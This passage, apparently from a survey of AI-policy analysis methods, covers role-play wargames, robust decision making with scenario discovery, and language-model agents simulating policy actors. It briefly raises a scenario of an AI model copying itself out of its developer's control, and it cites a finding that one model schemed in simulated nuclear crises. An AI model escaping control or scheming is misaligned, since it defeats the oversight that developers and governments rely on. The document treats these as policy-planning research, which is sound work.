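Researchers have compared role-play with the outcomes of ordinary conflicts, though they can't yet compare these games with a real AGI crisis. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green reported a test using six real disputes, such as one over nurses' pay. Participants who simply predicted what the parties would decide were right 28 percent of the time, and game theorists were right 37 percent of the time. When groups acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64 percent of the time.

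That is a large advantage, and the role-players were mostly students, not experts. But a single game can mislead, since about one in three produced the wrong prediction even though participants chose from a short list of possible decisions. An AGI crisis has no such list, and unlike the people who described the six disputes, the writers of an AGI scenario may not know what the parties would care about.

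In a 2011 follow-up, Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked people to think carefully about each party's point of view and predict its decision without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 percent of the time, against 28 percent for guessing. Groups that played the parties and dealt with one another were right 60 percent of the time. The benefit seems to come from the interaction. If that carries over to AI, Intelligence Rising, with its rival teams, should be a better guide to how China might react than an American committee discussing China. The result also counts against written scenarios in which one author imagines every side.

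Some game designers want data suited to statistical analysis. War on the Rocks describes Tantalus, a game about deterring cyberattacks whose makers treat games as laboratories that produce large datasets. Each player chooses an action before receiving any threats from the others, so the researchers have a record of what the player intended to do before anyone made a threat. Language models can also play such games, which makes it easier to run them many times, but it is unclear whether the models behave like officials.

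RAND could move in this direction without giving up its discussions. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with participants who can quickly identify the attacker, to see how much that capability helps. The comparison would be much stronger if RAND chose at random which groups received the capability. Suppose 8 of 10 groups with it sought Chinese help in the first turn, against 3 of 10 without it. If the capability made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur about 7 percent of the time. Those 20 runs would take roughly 240 participants, about twice as many as played Viral Uplift.

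## Exploratory modelling and the search for scenarios in which a policy fails

Once somebody has written fixed rules for its actors to follow, a simulation can repeat a policy test thousands of times without the participants that a role-playing exercise needs. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses such a simulation of the market for large language models to compare ways of regulating it.

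### Five policies in one simulated market

The model has six companies, named after OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. Each starts with its own capital, level of technology, safety spending and market share, and decides how far to restrict access to its AI models. OpenAI begins with 35 percent of the market and fairly closed models, while DeepSeek begins with 3 percent and very open models. The 2,000 users are split equally among six types, including technical experts, people who care mostly about price and people who care mostly about safety. Each user tends to choose the company with the best mix of technology, price, safety and popularity, but the choice is partly random and switching carries a penalty.

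A simulated government applies one of five policies. Zhang and Zhang ran each policy 100 times, for 20 time steps per run, and scored the results on a welfare index that combines innovation, benefits to users and companies, and harm to everyone else.

| Policy | Average welfare score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40,005 | |
| No company may exceed 35% of the market | 40,559 | 1.4% |
| Subsidies for open models | 41,016 | 2.5% |
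| Tax on harm to others | 44,461 | 11.1% |
| Combined package | 45,275 | 13.2% |

Zhang and Zhang conclude that governments need several instruments because the market fails in several ways at once. In their results, however, the tax alone achieves 85 percent of the package's gain, and the package beats it by only 814 points. If running the extra programmes has social costs that the index doesn't count, and these exceed 814 points, the tax alone is the better choice.

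The tax was also likely to do well, since it targets harm and the index counts harm as a loss. Its score depends on the tax rate and the weight of harm in the index, and Zhang and Zhang don't state either. A more generous subsidy or a different weight might have changed the ranking of the policies. They also report that innovation hardly varied between policies and take this as evidence against the fear that regulation stifles it. That result depends on how the simulated companies set their research budgets when taxed.

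The runs barely tested the market-share cap. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results. If one company has 35 percent of the market, the lowest possible total is 0.207, which occurs when the other five have 13 percent each. Without any intervention, the average was 0.190, and 95 percent of runs were at or below 0.204. If these figures describe the market at the end of a run, companies almost never ended above the cap's limit even when no cap was in force. The small gain from the cap therefore doesn't show what it would do in a market that one company dominates.

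By a standard measure of effect size, the package's gain is about 18 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The figure is so high because every run uses the same assumptions and changes only the random draws, so the results barely vary. Without intervention, their standard deviation is about 1 percent of the average. The checks on the ranking changed only the number of users and the number of runs. They make it very likely that the package wins in this simulated market, but they don't test whether it would still win if users switched more readily or harm grew faster with market share.

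### Starting from the failures

Zhang and Zhang chose their five policy scenarios before running the model. Robust decision making runs the model first and derives the scenarios from the results. The method came out of arguments at RAND about combat simulations. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions, and the sceptics asked what use insight was from a model nobody trusted to predict. RAND researchers later found that such models were better used to look for the conditions under which a plan would fail.

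The analyst begins with four lists. For a law that requires outside testing of AI models, they might look like this:

- uncertain factors, such as the share of careless developers, the number of qualified testers and the cost of moving a release abroad
- policy options, such as a compulsory test, a subsidy for testing or both
- relations, meaning the rules that lead from the first two lists to outcomes, usually in the form of a simulation
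- measures of success, such as serious incidents per year and the cost to developers

The computer then runs each policy under thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors. The analyst decides what counts as failure, such as more incidents than there would be without the law, and marks every run that meets the definition. Finally, an algorithm searches for the simplest ranges of inputs that contain most of the failures. This step is called scenario discovery, and those ranges are the scenario.

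Two numbers describe how good such a scenario is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the ranges, and density is the share of runs inside the ranges that are failures. Suppose the testing law fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the search offers three candidates (the numbers are invented):

| Conditions | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving abroad is cheap | 300 | 95 | 95% | 32% |
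| Moving abroad is cheap and testers are scarce | 90 | 72 | 72% | 80% |
| Both, and most developers are careless | 50 | 48 | 48% | 96% |

The first candidate catches nearly every failure, but two-thirds of the runs inside it are false alarms. The third has almost no false alarms but misses half the failures. Most officials would probably find the second candidate the most useful, because it has only two conditions to watch and suggests a remedy, which is to train more testers before the law takes effect. *Scenario discovery*, an introduction to the method, warns that coverage, density and ease of interpretation often compete, and that the last is highly subjective.

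The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a modelling tool for transport planners, the search starts with all the runs and tests cutting a thin slice from the top or bottom of each input's range. It makes the cut that most increases the proportion of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats. In *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the open-source modelling package EMA Workbench, the algorithm searches 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. Each cut removes about a tenth of the remaining runs, so it takes about 28 cuts to reach the first result, a set of 45 runs that are all of interest. Density rises from 10 to 100 percent, and coverage falls to 51 percent. But the result restricts six inputs, which is too many for most people to keep in mind. An analyst could go back several cuts and accept some false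 alarms, then repeat the search on fresh runs to see whether it finds similar ranges.

Once the analyst knows where a policy fails, they change the policy and test it again. The new version often includes signposts, which are conditions to monitor, and a planned response to each. For example, a law that requires AI systems to be tested might suspend its deadlines if the wait for testers exceeds three months.

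### A carbon tax in 1,611 futures

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of robust decision making, illustrates the method with Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert built an agent-based model in which producers choose between energy technologies and learn about new ones from each other.

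The model had thirty uncertain inputs. The researchers kept only settings that reproduced economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies from 1950 to 2000, and picked 1,611 varied futures from those. Even among these, projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. For each future they calculated every policy's regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy available. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technology faced few barriers. Otherwise the combination did best, and when another policy beat it, the margin was usually small. A further search through inputs left out of the main comparison found no plausible counterexample.

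This supports a combination much more strongly than the market simulation does, because the conclusion held when the assumptions changed. Fifty years of data ruled out many settings of the energy model. Someone building an AI version would have only a few years of data on AI companies, from a market that has changed enormously, and could rule out far fewer settings.

### Plans for AI governance

Max Reddel proposed using these methods on AI policy in a two-part series of forum posts, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The first part, *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, argues for using agent-based models to explore many futures over using models to predict one. The second part applies the four lists to AI governance and suggests entries for three. Its uncertain factors include the pace of capability gains, the number of secret laboratories and the public's willingness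 to push back. Its policy options include audits, licences and monitoring of the chip supply chain. Its measures of success include public trust, the cost of compliance and how often AI systems cause harm.

Reddel would then use the computer to design policies as well as test them. After a first round has found the futures in which things go badly, an evolutionary algorithm generates packages of policies for those futures, keeps the best and varies them. It looks for packages in which any improvement on one criterion of success would mean doing worse on another. The analyst retests these packages in tens of thousands of futures and shows the decision-maker the trade-offs between them.

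Reddel discusses the relations only in general terms, although they are the hardest part. A modeller has to specify, for example, how much public trust falls after an accident, or how likely a laboratory is to hide a training run once audits begin. In the second post, Reddel sketches two models, one of fairness and one of existential risk, and calls both very rough and preliminary. Neither has equations, code or results. When a reader asked for a working example, Reddel knew of no one who had applied the full approach to AI governance.

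A 2026 project proposal recommends building the missing software, either as an open-source model that think tanks can adapt or through a consultancy that adapts it for them. It focuses particularly on plans more detailed than general strategy. At what it calls the operational level, governments might buy spare chipmaking machines in case an attack on Europe damages the factories of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones. At the tactical level, a think tank might have two days after a siege of Taiwan begins to reach the right American officials, with a different proposal ready depending on which party is about to take office.

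The proposal argues that such planning involves too many combinations for people to write scenarios by hand. Three kinds of Chinese action, four possible fates for Taiwan's chip factories and three yes-or-no preparations by the United States already make 96 combinations. That is a fair reason to use a computer, though many of the combinations would call for the same response. The proposal acknowledges that if several think tanks adapt one base model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas their errors are more independent now. That seems a serious drawback, since one benefit of having many think tanks is that some may have prepared for what others missed. Language models have made the programming easier, but modellers can't learn from them how a Chinese or American official would behave.

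Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies cover what a company will do before releasing a dangerous model, but include little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is. Mengesha cites robust decision making as an alternative to plans that depend on an agreed forecast. People who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still disclose what they would do if one began.

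The main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, and might require a bond that a company forfeits if it doesn't act as promised.

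Mengesha presents no simulation either, but the registry could supply the behavioural rules that Reddel's plan lacks. For example, a modeller could program a filing of the form "if a rival's model escapes, we will cut off outside access within a day". Mengesha warns that organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, so a modeller should treat compliance as another uncertain factor.

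Someone could also start with the market simulation, which already runs. Several thousand runs with different values for the tax rate, the weight on harm and users' willingness to switch would show where the combined package performs worse than the tax alone. This would be a smaller project than modelling existential risk, and it would test the claim that several instruments are better than one.

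### Futures the model can't represent

The simulation runs cover only futures that the model's variables can describe, however many runs the computer makes. Without a variable for what counts as a release, for example, the search can't find a case where a developer avoids a testing law by calling its new AI model an update. A claim that the law worked in 97 percent of 50,000 futures could then mislead officials more than a few written scenarios would, because it sounds thorough.

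Mogensen and Thorstad discuss this as unawareness, the failure to consider a possibility that matters to the decision. Practitioners reply that their first list of factors is provisional. They ask participants to suggest new futures and policies during the analysis, and they add each suggestion to the model. This helps, but somebody has to think of the loophole. The automatic search for counterexamples can't find it, because it only tries new values of existing variables. Role-playing exercises can help people think of loopholes.

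A second reply is that a policy that copes with a wide range of known futures is also more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this argument but aren't sure they accept it. It is convincing for measures that would be useful in many kinds of crisis, such as keeping spare testers available, but less so for a policy that an algorithm has tuned to do well in one particular model.

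### Probabilities hidden in the ranges

Robust decision making appeals to people who don't trust anyone's probabilities for advanced AI, but the analyst still has to decide which input values to try and how often. In the discussion under *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, Reddel explained that researchers usually sample each input uniformly so that they don't neglect any part of its range. That is sensible for exploration, but the number of failures they count depends partly on how they sample.

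The simple version of the testing law, with half of all developers careless, shows how much. Without the law the incident rate is 10.4 percent. With it, the rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × r

where r is the incident rate among careless developers that have to take a test. The law fails if r is 18.8 percent or more. If the analyst samples r evenly between 4 and 20 percent, the law fails in 7.5 percent of runs. Another analyst, who suspects that passing a test makes careless developers bolder, extends the range to 30 percent, and the law fails in 43 percent of runs. A third keeps the original range but describes it as one incident for every 5 to 25 developers and samples that number evenly. The law now fails in 1.6 percent of runs. None of the three has stated a probability, but readers will naturally treat these figures as probabilities.

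The best defence of the method is that its main result is the boundary at which the policy fails, not the share of failures. All three analysts would find the same boundary, 18.8 percent, and an official can then ask whether a rate that high is believable. Robalino and Lempert went further and mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of obstacles to new technology, so readers could look up their own beliefs on the map. Used this way, the method postpones the argument about probabilities until people know which ones matter. Coverage and density still depend on the sampling, so an analyst should recalculate them with other ranges.

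An analyst who recommends a policy because it does well in more futures than its rivals can no longer use this defence. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that counting futures this way requires a measure of sets of futures, and that this measure behaves like a uniform probability distribution. Exactly one of the futures will occur, so they find it hard to see how the measure could be anything else.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence of analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. If the evidence is so poor that even a perfectly rational person would hold a set of distributions and not settle on one, then no single distribution is correct, so the weight on each isn't the probability that it is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this will persuade everyone. Writers on deep uncertainty often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests they think correct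 ones exist.

One commenter on Reddel's first post drew the opposite lesson, suggesting that an analyst who has no idea which of n outcomes will happen should give each a probability of 1/n and calculate the expected value. In the commenter's example, an action could lead to a gain of 1,000, a gain of 500 or a loss of 500, and doing nothing leads to zero. With equal probabilities, the action is worth 333 on average, so it is better than doing nothing. Another commenter pointed out that adding a plausible scenario changes all the weights. If the bad outcome could happen in three ways and the analyst lists them separately, the average falls from 333 to zero. McBurney and Parsons's weighted count of scenarios also depended on how the scenarios were split. Reddel said that expected values are still useful and objected mainly to averaging a few runs of a complex model and stopping there.

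The result can also depend on whether the analyst counts the futures in which a policy is best or those in which it is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to voting. Suppose a tax is best in 40 percent of futures and a tax with a subsidy is best in 60 percent. If the analyst splits the second option into a version with a large subsidy and a version with a small one, each may be best in only 30 percent, and the tax alone then ranks first. Counting the futures in which each option is acceptable avoids this, because both versions can be acceptable in the same future. But the analyst then has to decide what is acceptable, and a demanding threshold can bring the problem back.

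There is little evidence on whether the method leads to better long-term decisions. The studies that Mogensen and Thorstad mention examine how people use and perceive the tools, since the policies' long-run effects haven't happened yet. In *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Thorstad also defends such methods as rules of thumb for institutions. He argues that building and analysing a set of plausible futures can help an organisation decide effectively, without being a new theory of what makes a decision right. This makes the problem of hidden probabilities less serious, because a rule of thumb can work despite imperfect foundations. But it also makes the lack of a track record matter more, since results are the main reason to trust a rule of thumb.

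### The same runs for a different purpose

A reader of Reddel's second post asked how exploratory modelling differed from MTAIR, a project that mapped arguments about AI risk, with plans to add probabilities. The reader first guessed that exploratory modelling would handle deep uncertainty better, but then noticed that MTAIR was also meant to show which safety strategies would work under different assumptions.

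MTAIR and exploratory modelling both involve running a model thousands of times, but they choose the inputs for different purposes. MTAIR's plan was to draw inputs from experts' estimates, so if 5 percent of runs ended in catastrophe, that would be an estimate of its probability. In exploratory modelling, the inputs are chosen to cover the range of possibilities, and the results show where a policy fails. MTAIR's output is more useful to someone who trusts the experts and has to compare AI risk with other risks, while exploratory modelling is more useful to people who will never agree on the inputs but might agree on a policy.

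An analyst could also run scenario discovery on a model like MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument. Suppose each of the six premises has a probability of either 20 or 80 percent, which makes 64 combinations, and the analyst marks those where the risk of catastrophe exceeds 5 percent. Seven qualify, the one with all six premises high and the six with exactly one low. The rule "at least five premises are high" describes them perfectly, but the usual algorithm can't express it because it sets a separate range for each input. Requiring four particular premises to be high gives a density of 75 percent but a coverage of only 43 percent. Requiring five raises density to 100 percent and lowers coverage to 29 percent. The algorithm does much better when a few inputs cause most of the failures, as in the testing example, than when many contribute equally.

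## Language models as simulated policy actors

A simulation of AI policy needs a way to decide what each company or government does next. Zhang and Zhang's market model used formulas, and Reddel's proposal did not specify how laboratories would behave once audits began. With language-model agents, the modeller describes each actor in words and has a language model write the actor's decisions.

### How such a simulation runs

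*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, an early system of this kind for exercises in which players may propose any action. The program sends the language model a description of a player's role and outlook, the situation and a record of the game so far, followed by the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Once every player has an answer, another call to the model, acting as moderator, combines the plans into a story of the next month or year. The program adds this story to the record, which all players receive before the next turn. Hogan and Brennen produced events that no player had planned, such as civil unrest, simply by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the moderator's instructions.

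One test of the system used HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. A small group of people may need twenty minutes or more, while the simulation took less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card. Some of the time was saved because a single simulated player stood in for the whole group, so there was no discussion.

In a simulation with fixed rules, a developer might skip a safety test whenever two competitors have skipped theirs. It can do nothing else, but anyone can trace the result to the rule. A developer played by a language model might ask the regulator for an extension or publish a competitor's test results, even if the modeller never thought of either. However, the modeller can no longer trace a decision to a specific rule, and the same prompt may produce a different decision next time. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and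 Törnberg, 2025) argues that language models make simulated people more lifelike but make it even harder to check a simulation against the world, which was already the weak point of agent-based models.

In Hogan and Brennen's second example, two simulated leaders dispute a province. The prompts told "doves" to avoid war at all costs and "hawks" to pursue their goal even if it required starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one dove and one hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. These results are sensible but could easily mislead an analyst. They show that the model follows its instructions, which is necessary for a useful simulation, but they provide very little evidence about how often hawkish leaders fight. Hogan and Brennen also warn against trusting the raw frequencies.

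### Plausible behaviour as evidence

The published version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026), covers 35 studies that used language-model agents to represent human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments of whether the behaviour seemed believable, and 22 used such judgments as their main check. In some cases, a language model made the judgment.

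Comparing a simulation with known social patterns is a better test, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of those patterns. The same problem affects newer work such as *PoliticalSim* (2026). Its simulated elections for a single seat behaved as political theory predicts, and its wealthier simulated voters tended to support conservative parties, but textbooks describe both patterns. More usefully, researchers can turn off one mechanism, such as party discipline, and see how the simulated legislators' behaviour changes.

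The review also found that most of the studies reported a single run. Cost is one reason. A modest simulation with 100 agents might make 100,000 calls to a language model, which cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values for each of two inputs, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs and would have cost $5,000 or $100,000. Exploratory modelling, which depends on thousands of runs with different inputs, is therefore much easier with agents that follow fixed rules.

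### PolicyCast: testing the agents against records

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated policy debate with documented outcomes. Its test set, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. The language model receives a short summary of a policy and, in some tests, a list of earlier events. The design calls for evidence dated before the decision, and the researchers keep later evidence for scoring.

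The model must predict whether a bill will become law, which of 34 kinds of actor (such as chipmakers or frontier AI labs) the policy materially affects, and whether it benefits or harms each affected actor.

For the question of who is affected, Le and colleagues use the F1 score. Precision, P, is the share of the actors named by the model that really are affected, and recall, R, is the share of the affected actors that the model names. Then

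F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a bill affects five actors and the model names eight, four of them correctly. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.62. For predictions of benefit or harm, the researchers calculate an F1 score for each answer and average the two to get macro-F1. This stops a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer, which would be right 64 percent of the time here but get a macro-F1 of only 0.39.

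The main experiment compared three ways of asking about 153 policies from 2024 or later. With a joint prompt, the model gives all the actors' answers at once. With separate agents, it answers once for each actor, in that actor's role. In the third version, the separate agents read one another's answers and may revise their own.

| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is affected (F1)** | | | |
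| Joint prompt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Separate agents | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Separate agents, revised | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| **Benefit or harm (macro-F1)** | | | |
| Joint prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents, revised | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The joint prompt scored highest in every comparison, and its lead over the unrevised agents on benefit or harm was 0.07 to 0.12. The separate agents did especially badly at identifying who is affected. Their F1 was barely higher than the 0.24 that a program would get by always answering "affected". Such a program would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.14, because only 711 of the 5,202 possible pairs of policy and actor count as affected.

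Le and colleagues think the joint prompt does better because the model can compare all the actors. That is plausible, but the joint prompt also asks for a neutral analyst's view, while each separate agent has to reason only from its own interests. An agent playing a chipmaker may find some way that almost any AI bill affects chipmakers. Asking a neutral analyst about one actor at a time would show which difference matters.

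Longer descriptions of the actors didn't reliably help. Telling DeepSeek-V3's separate agents what each actor does, wants and fears lowered their macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding sixteen examples of earlier policies, labelled with who gained and who lost, improved the score in eight of nine settings. An analyst with little time to prepare a simulation would probably do better to collect labelled examples than to write longer descriptions of the actors.

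### Discussion and persuasion

More conversation between agents did not consistently improve results. In a test of 20 rounds on 20 policies, letting agents send messages to chosen recipients lowered Qwen2.5-72B's macro-F1 by 0.09, and letting them all read each other's answers lowered it by 0.04. A debate format left the score unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4 percent of their answers. In a larger test on 151 policies, also over 20 rounds, accuracy rose while macro-F1 stayed flat or fell, because the revisions shifted towards the more common answer.

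All these agents had read the same summary, so they had little information to exchange. In a small pilot, each agent saw only the clause that applied to it, and discussion corrected three of 74 answers without making any correct answer wrong. The agents in the pilot also had to give reasons, which may explain the improvement instead of the private information. Real negotiators know different things, so a simulation that gives everyone the same briefing leaves out the exchange of information, which is one of the main purposes of talking.

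The most revealing experiment, by Le and colleagues, tested persuasion in 121 cases where an agent had accepted another's proposal for joint action. They restarted the recipient from the same point several times, changing only what it was told, and had another language model judge whether the recipient then took the proposed action.

| What the recipient received | Took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
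| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action named as an available option | 40.5% |

The third row suggests that the recipient responded to being shown the option and that the arguments added nothing. With only the first two rows, the pitch would look persuasive. The five-point gap between the pitch and the bare option could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that arguing made things worse.

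A transcript in which a simulated minister hears an argument and changes course is therefore not evidence that the argument would work on a real minister. Whoever decides which options appear in the prompt may have more influence on the outcome than any of the agents. Agenda-setting also matters among people, but the experiment had no human participants for comparison. It tested only DeepSeek-V3, and only on proposals that the recipient had already accepted once, so it doesn't show whether a good argument could persuade an agent inclined to refuse.

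Agents also describe changes that haven't happened. In one simulated debate over America's 2022 chip export controls, agents reported 13 changes of position in their written answers, but none changed its formally recorded position. In another set of runs, agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which joined American and Chinese actors. When the instructions called for a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. An analyst could therefore have concluded that cooperation was hopeless or common, depending on which instructions the agents received.

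### Limits of the PolicyCast results

The three models in the main experiment are old. A stronger model might play a separate role better or make better use of a discussion, so the size of the joint prompt's advantage may not carry over. GPT-3.5 has the advantage that its stated training data ends in 2021, well before the policies it was tested on. However, it gave a detail suggesting prior knowledge for four of six questions about events from 2023 onward, so either some of the answers were guessable or the stated date is unreliable.

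The answers used for scoring are also imperfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the answers for the 34 kinds of actor from expert analyses, so a high score means agreement with one language model's reading of what experts expected, not with measured gains and losses. Two people who labelled a different sample of 90 cases agreed on 72 percent of them. They agreed on 95 percent of the cases that both had marked as either benefit or harm, so they disagreed mostly about whether there was a clear effect.

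Le and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on earlier cases. With the actors grouped into 12 broad categories, it scored 0.62 on identifying who is affected and 0.85 on identifying whether they benefit or are harmed. Both scores were at least 0.17 higher than those of the larger models, which had not been trained on these cases. This large gain took little computing power, but some of it may come from the model learning how the labels were made, since automatic methods produced some of the training and test labels.

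Predictions of whether a bill passed can be checked more reliably, because official records show what happened to each of the 99 bills. Le and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that it predicted correctly. A prediction based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, while a language model that read the bill's text scored 0.80. Giving the model earlier events as well raised its score to 0.89, but hindsight may explain the gain. Of 289 events that the researchers verified in a sample, 229 came from analyses published after the bill's date. Experts probably write more about bills that pass, so having a list of events at all could reveal the outcome. A version with eight agents scored 0.96, but its models were trained after the dates of 64 percent of the bills.

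### Tests with models from 2026

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and options that university students received in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of decisions, and Gemini and Claude did so most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. This is roughly the level expected by chance, because each decision offered three to six options and random choices would match the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

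The drop is worrying for policy simulation, because an analyst usually wants to know what happens after the other side has responded. It doesn't prove that the models chose badly, since the students weren't experienced officials and another group of students might have disagreed with them. The models' explanations would also give an analyst who read nothing else too peaceful a picture. They heavily emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, even though all six models chose more severe actions in the second round.

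Simulations have had mixed results when compared with official records. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a simulation of European Parliament votes with an F1 score of 0.79, averaged across the possible votes. Party membership alone predicts many votes, so the score needs a baseline for comparison. The same paper cites a study in which debates between agents drifted to the left even when the agents had opposing political identities.

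The choice of model can affect the results of a simulation as much as the policy being tested. In simulated nuclear crises, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that Claude managed escalation carefully, GPT was too optimistic and Gemini schemed. The AI race experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse* used two to five players, and the pattern across the larger races differed between models. Someone who used a single model to test whether more competitors make a race more dangerous would therefore learn mostly about that model. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 simulated games about Greenland. It treats its results as properties of a model in a particular role, not of any country, and recommends using several models.

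### Insurance against AI failures

Despite these problems, researchers have begun using such agents to compare policy designs. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies would adopt AI more readily if they could insure themselves against its mistakes. Their simulation covers 300 days and has 300 companies, four AI suppliers, four private insurers and a backstop insurer for companies the private insurers turn away. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides for each company whether to adopt AI, renew a contract or seek insurance. It also conducts the bargaining, but formulas set the insurers' initial quotes.

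The losses have an unusual source. An AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks in a test environment, such as updating records and cleaning up files, and a program converted its mistakes into money. The companies faced the same mistakes with and without insurance. Yuan and colleagues also replaced the language model's decisions with fixed rules in the version with insurance. These are averages over three runs:

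| | Language model, no insurance | Language model, insurance | Fixed rules, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Companies insured at the end | none | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

Insurance seems to help, but the last column casts doubt on how much. When offered the same insurance, rule-following companies bought half as much and went bankrupt about as often as the language model's companies did without insurance. Yuan and colleagues report no results for rule-following companies without insurance, so the effect of offering it to them is unknown. There is also no evidence that real managers would buy insurance as readily as Qwen3-8B does.

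Part of the rise in adoption also comes from an assumption in the program. The program accepts a decision to adopt AI only if the model's score for it passes a threshold, which a formula lowers slightly when insurance is available. Without insurance, the formula also counts adoption by a company's neighbours at only 80 percent of its value. The direction of the result held in 14 further tests with different prices, losses and other inputs, but all of them kept the formula's advantage for insured markets.

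The simulation also omits some of the usual problems with insurance. In it, insured companies don't become more careless, insurers pay valid claims before the program checks for bankruptcy, and no fault affects all of a supplier's customers at once. The last omission is serious for AI because thousands of companies may rely on the same model, and one flaw could produce more claims than the insurers can pay. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the simulation a proof of concept.

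*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses language models to make decisions for AI developers, funders and a regulator, and fixed rules for customers and test scores. The simulation can also run entirely on rules. The researchers use many rule-based runs to find the direction of an effect and a few language-model runs mainly to read the reasons behind decisions. In the simulation, keeping test questions secret usually brought developers' scores closer to what customers experienced, but widened the gap on a few tests. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for others to investigate.

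### Using the agents in a combined analysis

The safest use of language-model agents is to generate a list of possible moves. An analyst could have several models play a developer facing a compulsory test, collect the different responses and ask a lawyer which ones are feasible. A feasible loophole is worth adding to the argument model even if it appeared in only one run of a hundred. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) also favours using policy simulations to explore rather than predict. However, exploration will be biased if the agents reason too cooperatively, because they will miss the hostile moves that a policy most needs to withstand. Some agents should therefore be explicitly instructed to evade the rule.

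The agents' behaviour can also suggest rules for a simulation that takes less computing power. If the agents usually delay a release when a competitor fails a test, the modeller can write that down as a rule and vary its strength over thousands of runs. The modeller then needs evidence for the rule from company records or from people who have made such decisions.

Frequencies need much more checking before they go into a conditional probability table. If 14 of 20 simulated developers evade a law, that 70 percent rate describes the model and the prompt, not real companies. The analyst should first check whether the agents can keep track of the situation and calculate their own payoffs, then whether they predict past cases better than a single joint prompt and a simple rule do. The model can't have seen these cases in training. Repeating the simulation with other models and reworded instructions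 shows how much the result depends on those choices. To claim that an argument or a treaty offer changed behaviour, the analyst also needs a comparison run that only names the same option.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't simulate a population without its participation, and that somebody must be accountable for how officials use the results. These conditions matter more for simulations of workers whose jobs a policy may affect than for simulations of a chipmaker, because a real chipmaker has lobbyists who can correct errors about its position. Asking some actual workers would also be the best available check on the agents that simulate them.

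## Designing a combined analysis of one policy question

An analyst using an argument model, scenarios and a simulation on the same question must decide what order to run them in and what to carry from one to the next. Environmental researchers have dealt with a similar problem for more than twenty years. Many use a procedure called story-and-simulation, in which scenario writers and modelers revise each other's work in rounds.

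### Stories, models and the numbers between them

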